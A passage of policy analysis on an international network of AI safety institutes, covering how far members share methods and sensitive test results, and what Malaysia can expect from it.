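There is good evidence that technical cooperation can outlast a change of government. All ten founding members were still listed as members in July 2026, even though the new American government had renamed its institute and rejected much of the earlier language about safety. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, and the network's 2026 document relies heavily on NIST's draft guidance. American and British staff have written a joint paper on how to analyse test logs. Better methods help every member, and sharing them seldom reveals secrets.

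The members have been much more careful with sensitive results. The three joint exercises used public tests or adapted versions of them, mostly on open-weight models. The United States co-led the first exercise but was not among the participants listed for the second or third. The published reports give no reason, and staffing may have mattered more than policy.

National interests were present from the beginning. On the day the network first met, the US government announced a separate taskforce, with members from the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency, to test models for national-security risks. One of its purposes was to maintain American leadership in AI. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states more directly that CAISI takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter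 authoritarian influence", and will continue to advocate for US interests.

The September 2026 dispute over British access to new American models is stronger evidence of the limits. Britain lost early access for a time, even though it coordinates the network and has one of its most experienced institutes. A small country without that record is unlikely to be treated better.

Security can also be a legitimate reason to withhold a result. A detailed report on how a model breaks into networks could help criminals, and Canada's institute recommends keeping some cyber, chemical and biological test data private. But a government can also cite security when its real aim is to protect its own companies or keep an advantage, and outsiders will find it hard to tell the difference.

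Malaysia can therefore rely on the network's published methods, and probably on help with testing in Malay. It should not rely on another government to warn it about a dangerous model before release unless they have an agreement that specifies which findings must be passed on and how quickly. The first such agreement would be with Singapore, which already tests in Malay.
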